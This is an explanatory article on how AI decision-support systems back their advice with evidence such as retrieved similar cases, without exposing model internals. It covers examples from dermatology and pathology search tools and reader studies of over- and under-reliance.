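# Explanations that support human decisions with a model's evidence without revealing its internals

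## What does it mean to support a decision with evidence and leave the model closed?

An evidential explanation supports a computer system's advice by giving the person making the decision evidence that bears on the answer, without describing how the system computed it. Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark mole on a patient's back and runs the picture through a program trained on thousands of earlier pictures. The program labels the mole "malignant" and shows five similar lesions from past patients, each with the result of its biopsy, the laboratory examination of tissue that settles what a lesion was. Four were melanomas and one was a harmless mole. The dermatologist must then decide whether to cut into the patient's mole.

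Nothing on her screen describes the calculation. The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training rather than a programmer. A printout of that arithmetic would be no use to her, but she can compare the five pictures with her patient's mole. She may find the resemblance convincing, or she may notice that all four melanomas have a ragged border that the mole lacks. Either way, the biopsy results are facts about those five patients that don't depend on what happened inside the network.

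A mechanistic explanation, by contrast, would describe which features of the picture the network picked up and how it combined them into a label. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation, each with a question a doctor might ask. A doctor who wants to know which steps the system took needs a trace-based explanation, which is mechanistic. But a doctor who asks what share of similar patients recovered on a treatment, or what the treatment's biological basis is, can get a full answer from someone who has never looked inside the program.

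This evidence mostly takes one of three forms. A system can retrieve similar cases, usually ones whose outcome is known, as in the mole example. It can list the findings in the present case for and against each possible answer, sometimes with a number for how strongly each one counts. Or it can cite the document or passage that is supposed to support a statement, so that the person can read it.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

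A spam filter acts on its own, moving a message to a folder usually before anyone has seen it, so its value depends almost entirely on how often it is right. The dermatologist's program only advises, so its value depends on how good her decision is once she has seen the output. A very accurate program could add nothing if it were right only about the lesions she would have judged correctly anyway, while a mediocre one could help a good deal by giving her information she did not have.

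The difference matters because the doctor has information that the program lacks. She has heard that the mole doubled in size since spring, and she knows that the patient's sister had a melanoma, while the program had only one photograph. With only a label, she can accept it or overrule it, but she has hardly any way to combine the program's evidence with her own. The five past cases let her compare that evidence with what she knows about her patient. If the four melanomas all came from patients over seventy and her patient is nineteen, she can ask whether the resemblance still means much.

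Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this idea "informativeness". He lists it among the things researchers want from an interpretable model, along with trust, causal insight, transfer to new situations and fairness. He observes that training a model usually means reducing its errors, but when a person makes the decision, the real purpose is to provide useful information. The model's output is the most obvious way to convey that information, but it need not be the only one. Lipton gives the example of a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own, even if the adviser is sensible and the conference is a good choice. If the adviser adds that the conference favors large experiments, the student, who knows that half of hers have failed, can draw a conclusion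 that the adviser could not.

Lipton argues that an interpretation can be informative without revealing anything about the model's inner workings, an idea central to this field. His example is a diagnosis model that supports its diagnosis with similar cases.

He also offers a reason for this need. The usual way of scoring a model uses only its predictions and the true answers, so when people ask for more than a good score, they presumably have a goal that the score leaves out. In decision support, that goal concerns what the doctor does next, which can't be measured by comparing the model's labels with biopsy results.

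To help someone make a decision, evidence has to include the fact that connects with what the person knows. A case that Lipton uses to make a point about changing conditions also illustrates this. A model that predicted death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A system that acted on the prediction would give those patients lower priority and so remove the treatment that had kept them alive. Suppose the model instead advised a doctor by showing her past asthmatic patients. If the display included the treatment they received, she would have a fair chance of seeing what was wrong. If it showed only that five such patients had survived, the evidence would be accurate but would push her towards the mistake.

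### How the model works, and what else it can tell

Lipton divides approaches to interpretability into two kinds. Transparency explains how the model works. Post-hoc explanation comes after the prediction, does not require an understandable model, and answers a looser question: "what else can the model tell me?"

Lipton separates three levels of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's settings and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part has a meaning one can put into words, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it always arrives at the same solution. A model can be transparent at one level but not at another. Mathematicians understand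 the training procedure of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, well, but with enough inputs nobody can hold the model in mind, and he thinks it may then be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lipton's category of post-hoc explanation covers explanations in words, visualizations of what a model has learned, "local" explanations of what a prediction depends on near one particular input, and explanations by example. He points out that people are interpretable only through post-hoc explanation. Nobody can inspect the process by which a dermatologist recognizes a melanoma, and she may use a separate process to explain her judgement later. Post-hoc explanation is attractive in practice because designers can keep an opaque model without losing any of its accuracy. Lipton adds that his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, since some post-hoc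 techniques are meant to show what particular parts of a model do.

An explanation can therefore be post-hoc without being evidential. A saliency map, which marks the regions of a picture where a change would most affect the output, is post-hoc, but it describes the model. Unlike the five biopsied lesions, it gives no independent reason to think the mole malignant. Lipton's illustration of explanation by example is a tumour that the model classifies as malignant because "to the model it looks a lot like these other tumors". This combines a claim about the model, that these pictures lie close together in its internal representation, with a claim about the world, that those tumours turned out to be malignant. A doctor deciding about surgery relies mainly on the second claim. It is disputed whether an explanation that offers her only that claim counts as an "interpretation" of the model.

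The first claim raises the issue of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually led the model to its output. Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant and says that the fish is fresh. The fish is fresh, but she picked the place because it is near her flat. Her explanation is unfaithful, but it is still a good reason to eat there, while her real reason would not help you judge the food. An evidential explanation can also be unfaithful, and for a single decision it may still be enough. Her remark is not enough, though, to conclude that she is good at judging fish. Similarly, a doctor who assumes the program based its label on the five lesions may trust the next label more than she should.

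Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, explains the strategy. The second model's explanations may sound plausible without faithfully describing the first model's decisions. More generally, he warns that designers who tune explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to admissions officers who attribute discriminatory choices to "leadership" or "originality". He recommends that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation set a clear objective for it and show evidence that the explanation meets that objective. For advice to a decision-maker, the natural objective is a better decision, and testing for that requires an experiment with people.

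### Following advice when it is right and when it is wrong

Such experiments need names for two errors people make with advice. Over-reliance is following a system's advice when it is wrong, as when a driver follows her navigation app down a road she knows to be closed. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when a driver ignores the app's detour and gets stuck in the traffic jam it would have avoided. Designers of expert systems (programs that reason with rules taken from human specialists) hoped that explanations would prevent both. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) presents it as well known that, without explanation, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would be reluctant to accept a right one. But an explanation could easily reduce one error without reducing the other, since anything that makes advice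 more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and may well increase over-reliance.

The best outcome is complementary performance, in which person and system together do better than either alone. They can achieve this when they have different strengths, but the person has to know when to defer, which is hard. In a hypothetical set of 100 lesions, the dermatologist alone judges 80 correctly and the program 85, and both are wrong about the same 8. Both are then right about 73, only the program is right about 12, and only the dermatologist is right about 7. Because each lesion is judged either malignant or harmless, they disagree only about those last 19. If she always defers to the program, she gets 85 right, no better than the program alone. To beat it, she has to judge at least 13 of the 19 correctly, and the program's label alone gives her little help in telling which of them it got right.

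In the 8 cases where she and the program make the same mistake, the label agrees with her first impression and makes her surer of a wrong answer. A label can't correct these mistakes, but evidence could in principle help her correct some of them. If she and the program both classify a lesion as harmless, but three of the five retrieved lesions were melanomas, she has a reason to look again.

In a related point about trust, Lipton argues that it matters which cases a model gets right, as well as how often it is right. Handing over control to a model that errs only where people also err is not expected to make decisions worse. But if the model errs on cases that people handle well, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. Complementary performance arises in this second situation, and it depends on the person noticing which situation she is in.

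### Where the idea comes from

The practice is older than neural networks in medicine. MYCIN was a 1970s expert system for diagnosing infections and recommending treatment. When a user asked why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, it replayed its reasoning by translating the relevant rules into English. These explanations were mechanistic and faithful, but Lacave and Diez recount that a long chain of rules seldom formed a coherent argument.

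Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, concluded that such traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganize the actual line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result, which makes producing one a separate problem to solve. In their prototype, REX, the expert system ran as usual and produced clues about its reasoning. A filter selected which clues to pass to a separate module, which searched its own domain knowledge for concepts that would justify them. A last component put the result into English.

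Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the "line of reasoning", which the system followed, from the "line of explanation", which the explainer puts together afterwards. He thought human experts do much the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge, and he suspected that this freedom is partly why human explanations are so good.

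REX still relied partly on the system it explained, which supplied its clues. But Wick suggested going further. Where a system's strategy was too complicated for the user, the explanation could substitute a different one that was easier to understand, trading faithfulness for clarity. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998), in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, objected on practical grounds that the explainer had to redo much of the reasoning, finding causal chains that resembled those the expert system had already found. They preferred a second representation of the domain, designed for communication, which the expert system would fill in as it reasoned. A more worrying problem is that, by their description, REX built its chain from the input data to a conclusion the expert system had already reached. A capable explainer that is given the conclusion in advance may find a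 plausible route to it even when the conclusion is wrong.

In *Case-Based Explanation for Medical Diagnostic Programs, with an Example from Gynaecology*, Stamper, Todd and Macpherson (1994) observed that showing similar diagnosed patients is among the most accountable ways to assist a diagnosis, but that copying the nearest patient's diagnosis is often markedly less accurate than other statistical methods. They therefore used a more accurate method to define similarity. For patients with abdominal pain, they derived the measure from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a diagnosis as findings come in. This made the nearest-patient method as accurate as the Bayesian method itself. The new measure also matched clinicians' sense of similarity as well as a simple count of differing findings did.

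Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, generalized this approach to any trained model, such as a neural network or a decision tree. They used the model itself to measure distance, so the explanation consists of the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the new case. For a neural network, as Lipton describes the method, this means comparing the activity of the inner layers for the new case with their activity for each stored case and reporting the nearest. In case-based reasoning proper, which *DERMA* (2014), a paper on a melanoma diagnosis platform, describes, the system retrieves the most similar past cases and adapts them into its answer, so the cases it displays are the ones that produced the answer. A neural network labels a mole without consulting stored cases, and the program looks up the similar ones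 separately. A doctor could not tell from the screen which kind of system she was using.

Cases found in this way have one advantage over a reconstructed argument. Their outcomes were recorded before the model gave its label, so they can contradict it, as the one harmless mole among the dermatologist's five does. Whether the selected cases include such contradictions depends partly on who picks them and for what purpose. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) reported in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that simply supplying the nearest case had shortcomings, and they recommended choosing cases for their usefulness in an explanation. If "useful" comes to mean "agrees with the label", cases like the harmless mole will be left out.

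## How does a system find and show similar cases?

To show a dermatologist five similar moles, a program needs to measure how alike two moles are. A neural network makes this possible by turning each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. A good network gives similar pictures similar lists. Each list is like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions instead of two, where similar cases lie close together.

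### From a picture to a ranked list

Before the patient arrives, the program uses a neural network to embed every picture in the archive, and stores each embedding with the biopsy result. When the dermatologist submits a new picture, the same network embeds it, and the program measures how close the new embedding is to each stored one. It then shows the closest few cases with their outcomes. The program doesn't have to use the biopsy results to rank the cases.

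A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings q and x, each with n numbers,

cos(q, x) = (q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₙxₙ) / (|q| × |x|)

where |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An invented archive holds four moles, each with an embedding of only two numbers. The first number tracks how uneven the color is, and the second how ragged the border is. The new mole has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding here has length 1, so the similarity equals the top line of the formula. For case A, whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

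| Case | Embedding | Biopsy | Similarity | Similarity after halving the second number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | malignant | 0.96 | 0.974 |
| B | (1, 0) | malignant | 0.80 | 0.936 |
| C | (0, 1) | benign | 0.60 | 0.351 |
| D | (0.96, 0.28) | benign | 0.94 | 0.977 |

Case A, a melanoma, comes first. But another network might respond only half as strongly to ragged borders, which would halve the second number in every embedding, including the new mole's. Then D, a benign mole, would come first, by 0.977 to 0.974. A dermatologist who looks only at the nearest case would now see a benign mole instead of a melanoma, even though the four archived cases and their biopsy results are the same. Neither ranking is wrong, because each measures resemblance differently. Looking at the top three cases would avoid this problem here, because both rankings include two melanomas and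 one benign mole in the top three.

In a real embedding, a single number seldom has a meaning anyone could put into words, so the dermatologist can't tell from the numbers how much the border counted, and usually the engineer can't either.

Sorting also always produces a nearest case, even when the archive holds nothing like the new one, and users can't tell this from a display that shows only the ranking. Tizhoosh (2024), in *On Validation of Search & Retrieval of Tissue Images in Digital Pathology*, asks developers to count how often a search fails to return a relevant result, because these failures could lead to a misdiagnosis.

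Designers also have to decide how many cases to show. Tizhoosh sets the limit at five, because a pathologist has to inspect and verify each image and would find more a burden. Google's pathology search tool SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) shows about 15 per page, a number chosen after feedback from users who wanted variety. The outcome shown for each case can also be more detailed than a one-word label. *CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that predicts a patient's risk of future diseases from past medical records. Beside the prediction, the system shows what happened to similar patients, which the physicians who advised on the design wanted so they could verify the estimate.

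### How the cases relate to the advice

Some systems, such as SMILY, search for similar cases independently of any predictor. Google's *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (2019) likens the tool to reverse image search on the web, where the user submits a picture instead of words. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* that SMILY's embedding comes from a general-purpose network not trained on medical diagnosis. SMILY itself gives no diagnosis. If a hospital added a separate classifier, the label and the similar cases would come from different computations.

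Alternatively, the program can look for neighbours in the predictor's own embedding, as in the method of Caruana and colleagues. In *Composed Vision-Language Retrieval for Skin Cancer Case Search*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar method by Tschandl and colleagues, which takes its features from a classification network, as their baseline. On 888 pictures of skin lesions, the baseline's top-ranked case had the right diagnosis 77.6% of the time. Their own method, which searches with a picture and a written description together, reached 79.3%. This gain of 1.7 points is small, since each figure varied by about three points between rounds of testing.

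A system can search for similar cases in the classifier's own embedding or with an independent method, and the two designs can fail differently. Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma because of a dark patch. The same patch will probably place the mole among melanomas in the classifier's embedding, so the retrieved cases will seem to confirm the mistake. An independent search is more likely to find cases with a different diagnosis, but those cases don't show how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

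A third design makes the decision from the cases it shows. The simplest version is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k closest cases and gives the new one their most common label. With k = 3, it would label the invented mole malignant under either embedding. If the screen shows all k cases, the user sees exactly the cases that determined the label.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a more elaborate model related to this classifier. It sorts a dataset into clusters and picks one real case, the *prototype*, to represent each. It also learns which features matter for each cluster. One example uses cartoon faces that differ in color, shape, eyes and mouth. For one cluster, the model shows a green square face and marks color and shape as the features that matter, so the user knows to ignore the eyes and mouth.

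The mathematics describes how the model supposes the data arose. For each feature in each cluster, every possible value v gets the weight

g(v) = λ × (1 + c) if the feature matters and v is the prototype's value, and g(v) = λ otherwise.

In the faces example, λ is 1 and c is 50. If color matters and can be red, blue or green, a green prototype gives green a weight of 51 and the other two a weight of 1 each. The expected probability that a member of the cluster is green is then 51/53, or about 96%. If color doesn't matter, all three colors get equal weight. The model infers from the data the clusters, prototypes and important features that best fit this account. Each case may have features from several clusters, as a film fan's list may mix the tastes of a typical horror viewer and a typical action viewer.

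The Bayesian Case Model sorts cases into clusters but does not assign a diagnosis. To classify cases, Kim and colleagues passed each case's mixture of clusters to a separate classifier. The prototypes faithfully explain the clusters, but not how the classifier gets from clusters to a label. In their experiment, participants did better on a task that required understanding the clusters when they worked from the prototypes than from the output of a standard clustering model. However, they were not deciding whether to accept advice.

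All these designs look for cases that resemble the new one. A system could instead look for the past cases that most affected the prediction, which may not resemble the new case. For example, a program might predict the length of a hospital stay by fitting a straight line to five past patients, aged 40, 50, 60, 70 and 100. If a new patient is 70, the past 70-year-old is the most similar case, but the 100-year-old has the most influence on the prediction, because an age far from the average has more effect on the line's slope. If the 100-year-old had stayed ten days longer, the prediction would rise by about 3.0 days, compared with about 2.2 days for the same change to the past 70-year-old's stay.

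The direct way to measure a training case's effect on a neural network's prediction is to remove the case, retrain the network and compare the predictions. Doing this for thousands of cases takes far too long. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining by combining how strongly each training case affects the network's settings with how sensitive the new prediction is to those settings. The estimate can be rough for large networks. The method suits an engineer looking for mislabelled training pictures that caused an error. It is less useful to a doctor, because the case it finds would often look nothing like her patient and give her little to compare.

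### Searching an archive of tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and many hospitals now scan these slides. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) notes that a scan can measure 100,000 pixels in each direction. Archives rarely record where on the slide the interesting part is. A single embedding of the whole scan may fail to capture a small tumour among healthy tissue, but keeping thousands of embeddings per slide makes the search slow.

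PathSearch, whose current version dates from 2026, represents each pathology slide with 16 *tokens*, however large the slide. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The program cuts a slide into small square patches, discards those that are mostly background, and uses an existing pathology network, CONCH, to turn each remaining patch into 768 numbers. Sixteen small modules then each compute a weighted average across all the remaining patches, and these averages are the tokens. Each module learns its own weights, so one may emphasize patches that another nearly ignores. Training penalizes modules that produce similar averages.

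A further step merges the tokens into a single embedding for the whole slide. The developers trained the program to match this embedding to the pathologist's written report, using 6,926 slides and their reports. A language model corrected scanning errors in the reports and shortened each to at most 77 words, leaving out details such as tumour size that a reader can't infer from the tissue. Pathologists checked 500 summaries and found them all accurate. During training, the program processed batches of 128 slides and their 128 reports, and adjusted its settings to bring each slide's embedding closer to its own report's than to the other 127. Because slide and report embeddings can be compared directly, a pathologist can also search with a typed description.

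To compare two slides, the program reduces every token to a string of zeros and ones. For each of the new slide's 16 tokens, it finds the closest of the stored slide's 16 by counting the positions at which the strings differ. It then takes the median of these 16 smallest distances, so one patch of odd tissue can't spoil an otherwise good match. Finally, it puts this median and the distance between the two whole-slide embeddings on a common scale, adds them, and ranks the stored slides by the total.

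PathSearch makes 16 × 16 = 256 token comparisons for each stored slide. An older type of system that keeps 15% of a slide's 5,000 patches makes 750 × 750 = 562,500 comparisons. PathSearch's search time grows in proportion to the number of slides in the archive. The same is true of systems with a single embedding per slide, but they don't make the detailed comparison.

Tizhoosh prefers measured times to such formulas, and he insists on including the time needed to embed the new slide, since no search can start without it. PathSearch looks slower when embedding time is included. It took about 120 seconds to embed one slide on an ordinary graphics card, compared with 48 seconds for two older systems that embed only a tenth of the patches.

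Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on eight tasks and scored it mainly by majority vote. A search succeeds if the most common label among the five slides nearest to the new slide matches the new slide's own label.

| Tissue and label that had to match | PathSearch, top-5 vote | Best other system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung, kidney and breast: cancer type | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Prostate: benign or malignant | 86.2% | 84.2% |
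| Lung, frozen tissue: malignant or not | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| Lymph node: metastasis or not | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Ovary: cancer subtype | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| Breast: atypical or malignant | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Rare cancers in a mixed archive | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Liver: low or high risk | 81.0% | 80.1% |

PathSearch scores highest in every comparison, but often by a small margin. On the 231 liver slides, its lead is about two slides. In roughly one in five liver searches, at least three of the five slides shown had the wrong risk label. The high score for rare cancers is probably partly due to the archive covering several organs, since recognizing the organ rules out many wrong answers.

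The 16 tokens also add little to the top-5 score. When the developers ranked slides by the whole-slide embedding alone, the score dropped by only about 1% on average, and on the first task it was slightly higher. How the system summarizes the patches matters much more. A baseline that averages CONCH's patch embeddings scored 60.0% on the first task. As in the example with the four moles, representing the same slides differently changed which patients ranked highest.

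### Why a matching label is an imperfect test

Matching labels are easy to count, which is a good reason to use them, but they only roughly measure what a pathologist needs. In PathSearch's liver task, for example, pathologists grade the cancer from I to IV, but the retrieval score groups grades I and II as low risk and grades III and IV as high risk. If the new slide is grade II, a grade I slide counts as a success and a grade III slide as a failure. A pathologist hesitating between II and III would probably learn more from the grade III slide.

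In the skin-lesion search, Wang, Lin and colleagues define a relevant case as any case with the same diagnosis, and the dataset has three diagnoses. An ordinary mole with a smooth border therefore counts as a perfect match for one with a ragged border. A dermatologist worried about the ragged border gains little from that match.

A doctor may want to see similar cases that have a different label. Three pathologists helped Cai and colleagues design SMILY over several months, and they wanted the most similar-looking images from *different* diagnoses, to check that they had not missed one. One described this as a safety net: "what else could this look like?" A system tuned to match labels will tend to remove these look-alikes. Showing only cases that agree with the verdict can also mislead. Tizhoosh warns against reducing search to classification, but his remedy is to report the top-1, top-3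 and top-5 scores together, and all three are still based on labels.

Four pathologists who tried PathSearch as a diagnostic aid also rated the relevance of retrieved slides from 0 to 3. The developers turned these ratings into a score that gives more credit for putting relevant slides near the top. A score of 100 means that the system showed the five candidate slides that a pathologist rated highest, in the best order, even if none of them was especially relevant.

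On the liver slides, an older search system called SISH beat the CONCH baseline by 17 points on matching labels, 79.2% to 62.0%, but by less than two on the pathologists' ratings, 87.9 to 86.1. The two measures use different scales, and the ratings cover only 25 liver slides. Still, pathologists can apparently find one system's results nearly as relevant as another's even when its labels match much less often. The four rated systems came out in the same order on both measures, for liver and lymph node slides alike, so label matching seems reasonable for ranking systems, though poor for judging how much better one is than another.

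The pathologists also disagreed with each other. Their scores for the same PathSearch results on lymph node slides ranged from 76.7 from one reader to 93.5 from another, so no fixed measure of similarity could fully satisfy both.

### Letting pathologists say what they mean by similar

What counts as similar can change even within a single case. A pathologist may care about inflammation at one moment and want to ignore it the next. Cai and colleagues therefore gave SMILY's users three tools for adjusting the search without altering the network.

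The pathologist can crop the image to one region, such as a single gland, and the program searches with the crop. She can also pick search results that show what she is looking for. The program then averages their embeddings and uses the average as the new query, ignoring her original image. Picking results helps when a pattern spreads over the whole image and no crop can isolate it.

The third tool is a set of sliders for medical concepts, such as "fused glands", a sign that helps separate grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer. To build a slider, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of images that pathologists had marked as containing the concept from those of images without it. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, toward the images with the concept, represents more of that concept. About 20 marked images gave nearly the same direction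 as the full set. Moving the slider by 0.5 adds half of that direction to the query's embedding, and the program searches again from the new position.

In the example with four moles, the direction for ragged borders would be (0, 1). A shift of 0.5 moves the query from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 1.1). A stays first, and C rises from last to second. The dermatologist has in effect asked what her patient's mole would resemble if its border were more ragged.

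Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a refined search rated how much of the wanted feature the images contained, on a scale of 1 to 7. Cropping raised the average from 2.8 to 5.3, picking examples from 2.8 to 4.6, and the sliders from 2.6 to 5.4. In early versions, moving the "fused glands" slider down could bring up images with no glands, when users had expected glands that were not fused. The researchers fixed this by training the slider on the opposite concept. At its maximum, the same slider sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that looked like very fused glands.

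In the main study, twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images, chosen because other pathologists had disagreed about them. They used SMILY for three and an ordinary grid of similar images for the other three. With SMILY, they found the images more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and reported slightly less effort. The tools also raised their trust in the system, which they rated as more capable (6.0 against 4.7), and eleven of the twelve strongly preferred SMILY. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, but with 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could only have detected a large difference. Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle one would take a full clinical trial.

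Users paged through the ordinary grid looking for something relevant, but with SMILY they mostly stayed on the first page and changed the search, often switching between tools within one case. Some moved the "fused glands" slider through its range to see where their case fell between grade 3 and grade 4. Picking examples took a median of 86 seconds per attempt, compared with 15 for the sliders, partly because users had trouble telling whether the results were improving.

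Pathologists also used the tools to investigate the search itself. One kept getting images of a precancerous condition that he hadn't seen in his own case, and he began to doubt his reading. A surprising result like this might be noise, or it might point to something the doctor has missed. To find out, users cropped away the feature they suspected of causing the odd results and searched again. If those results disappeared, the feature had probably caused them. The pathologists could thus learn something about the program without seeing its internal workings.

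The same freedom can mislead a pathologist. Several were reassured when each refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. With the example tool, this reassurance is partly circular. Someone who suspects grade 4 and picks two grade 4 images moves the query towards grade 4, and will get more grade 4 images whatever the patient has. One participant had this worry about the sliders, and wondered how much of the result reflected his own interpretation. Cai and colleagues found no sign that diagnoses got worse, but they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. They suggest that the program could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or alert the user when a search finds more evidence for a diagnosis they aren't considering.

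## Do similar cases lead to better decisions?

The pathologists who tried SMILY trusted it and preferred it to an ordinary grid of images, but their diagnoses were not measurably more accurate. Measuring whether an aid improves decisions requires a *reader study*, in which clinicians judge cases with and without the aid and researchers compare their answers with the known outcomes.

Studies of whether similar cases improve decisions are hard to interpret because people may use only the cases' labels. Suppose a program shows a dermatologist six past lesions, five of them labelled "melanoma". She can compare the pictures with her patient's mole, or she can ignore them and answer "melanoma" because it is the most common label. Either way, her score will probably rise if the labels are usually right. But if she only counts labels, the program could have shown her just the word "melanoma" with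 the same effect.

A study can best tell whether clinicians compare the cases or just copy their labels by giving another group the program's prediction without any cases. Few studies do this. Without such a group, researchers can still calculate the score a reader would get by always copying the most common label on the screen. Developers use this majority vote to test retrieval. Readers who score higher than the vote must have contributed something of their own, and copying would have improved the scores of those below it.

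### Four pathologists and fifty slides

Wang and colleagues tested PathSearch with four pathologists from three medical centres, with 3 to 16 years of experience. Each pathologist first read 50 slides alone. On 25 lymph node slides, they judged whether breast cancer had spread there, and on 25 liver cancer slides, they chose one of four grades. A month later, they read the same slides in a new order, along with the five past slides that PathSearch ranked closest to each one. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25.

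| Pathologist | Liver grade, alone | Liver grade, with PathSearch | Lymph node, alone | Lymph node, with PathSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-career, first | 11 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Early-career, second | 12 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Mid-career | 14 | 18 | 24 | 25 |
| Senior | 14 | 22 | 19 | 24 |
| Average accuracy | 51% | 81% | 85% | 91% |

All four readers improved on liver slides, and the overall gain was large. On lymph nodes, the four readers together gained six correct answers, five of them from the senior pathologist. The other three barely changed. One of them fell from 92% to 88%, but this is a difference of one slide, which is too small to show harm.

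More worryingly, that reader's confidence rose, as did everyone else's, on both tasks. Average confidence rose from 7.40 to 8.01 for liver grading and from 8.13 to 8.87 for lymph nodes. The increase was mostly justified in this study, since accuracy mostly rose too. But because confidence rose whether or not accuracy did, a pathologist could not have used her own confidence to tell whether the retrieved slides had helped her.

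In the lymph node test, the four pathologists probably combined the retrieved slides with their own reading rather than just copying the diagnoses. On the full collection of 898 lymph node slides, the majority vote among PathSearch's five slides was right 84.1% of the time, and the single nearest slide 81.3%. If the 25 test slides were typical, a pathologist who always copied would have done no better than the four did alone. With the retrieved slides, the four reached 91%.

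The liver result is harder to judge. The vote correctly classified 81.0% of liver slides as low or high risk, but the pathologists had the harder task of naming the exact grade. A vote on exact grades would probably score below 81%, and so below the aided pathologists. However, the single nearest slide had the right risk group 88.7% of the time. If it also usually had the right grade, a reader who saw and copied that grade could have come close to the pathologists' result or passed it.

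There is reason to expect similar cases to help with grading, because pathologists differ in where they draw the lines between grades. Working alone, the four pathologists agreed on liver grades only a little more than they would by chance. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20. With PathSearch it was 0.54, and the share of slides on which all four agreed rose from 20% to 48%. Reference slides may have given them a common standard, but they would also agree more if they all copied the same labels, even if the labels were wrong. The rise in agreement doesn't show which of these happened.

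All the pathologists also worked without PathSearch first and with it second. After a month, few would recall individual slides, but they had practised the task once and may have taken more care when trying out a new tool. Either effect would make PathSearch look more helpful than it is. Researchers usually deal with this by having half the readers start with the aid. Practice could explain the 6-point gain on lymph nodes but is unlikely to explain the 30-point gain on liver grading.

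Wang and colleagues call for larger studies in ordinary clinical work before anyone relies on the tool, and they note that retrieval did not help every reader. The 26.5% increase in accuracy they report in summary is relative. Accuracy rose from 68% to 86% over both tasks, and most of the gain comes from 25 liver slides.

### Nine readers in Zurich

We can look more closely at copying in dermatology because two research groups tested similar cases on pictures from closely related collections and got opposite results. Both built their archive from HAM10000, a public set of about 10,000 close-up pictures of pigmented skin lesions sorted into seven diagnoses.

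In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) recruited a dermatologist with more than 25 years of experience and eight residents at the University Hospital Zurich. Each diagnosed a different random set of 100 pictures. After a day's break, each saw the same pictures again, turned upside down to make them harder to recognize. This time the six closest lesions from the archive appeared beside each picture, with colored edges showing their diagnoses.

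Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and all nine readers improved. The dermatologist went from 85 correct answers to 92, and the weakest resident from 38 to 79. Across all 900 readings, the readers corrected 224 wrong answers and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones.

Yet someone who had never studied skin could have outscored most of the readers by counting colored edges and choosing the most common diagnosis among the six retrieved lesions. This vote was right about 89% of the time, and seven of the nine readers scored below the vote for their own set of pictures. The other two, who had done best alone, achieved complementary performance. The dermatologist scored 92 against the vote's 89, and one resident scored 96 against 92.

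The other seven did not simply copy the vote, or they would have matched it. The nine readers made 136 mistakes with the retrieved cases in front of them, while the vote was wrong in fewer than 100 of the 900 readings. So in at least 36 readings, someone gave a wrong answer although the majority label was right, which is under-reliance. There was also over-reliance. Readers gave up 20 right answers, and they changed 12 of those to a wrong diagnosis that most of the retrieved lesions supported.

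The mix of pictures probably made the improvement look larger. Almost 80% of the test pictures showed ordinary moles, so answering "ordinary mole" every time would have scored nearly 80%, far above what the readers scored alone. Doctors rightly avoid this because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. The readers mistook 171 other lesions for melanomas when working alone and 81 when they had the retrieved cases.

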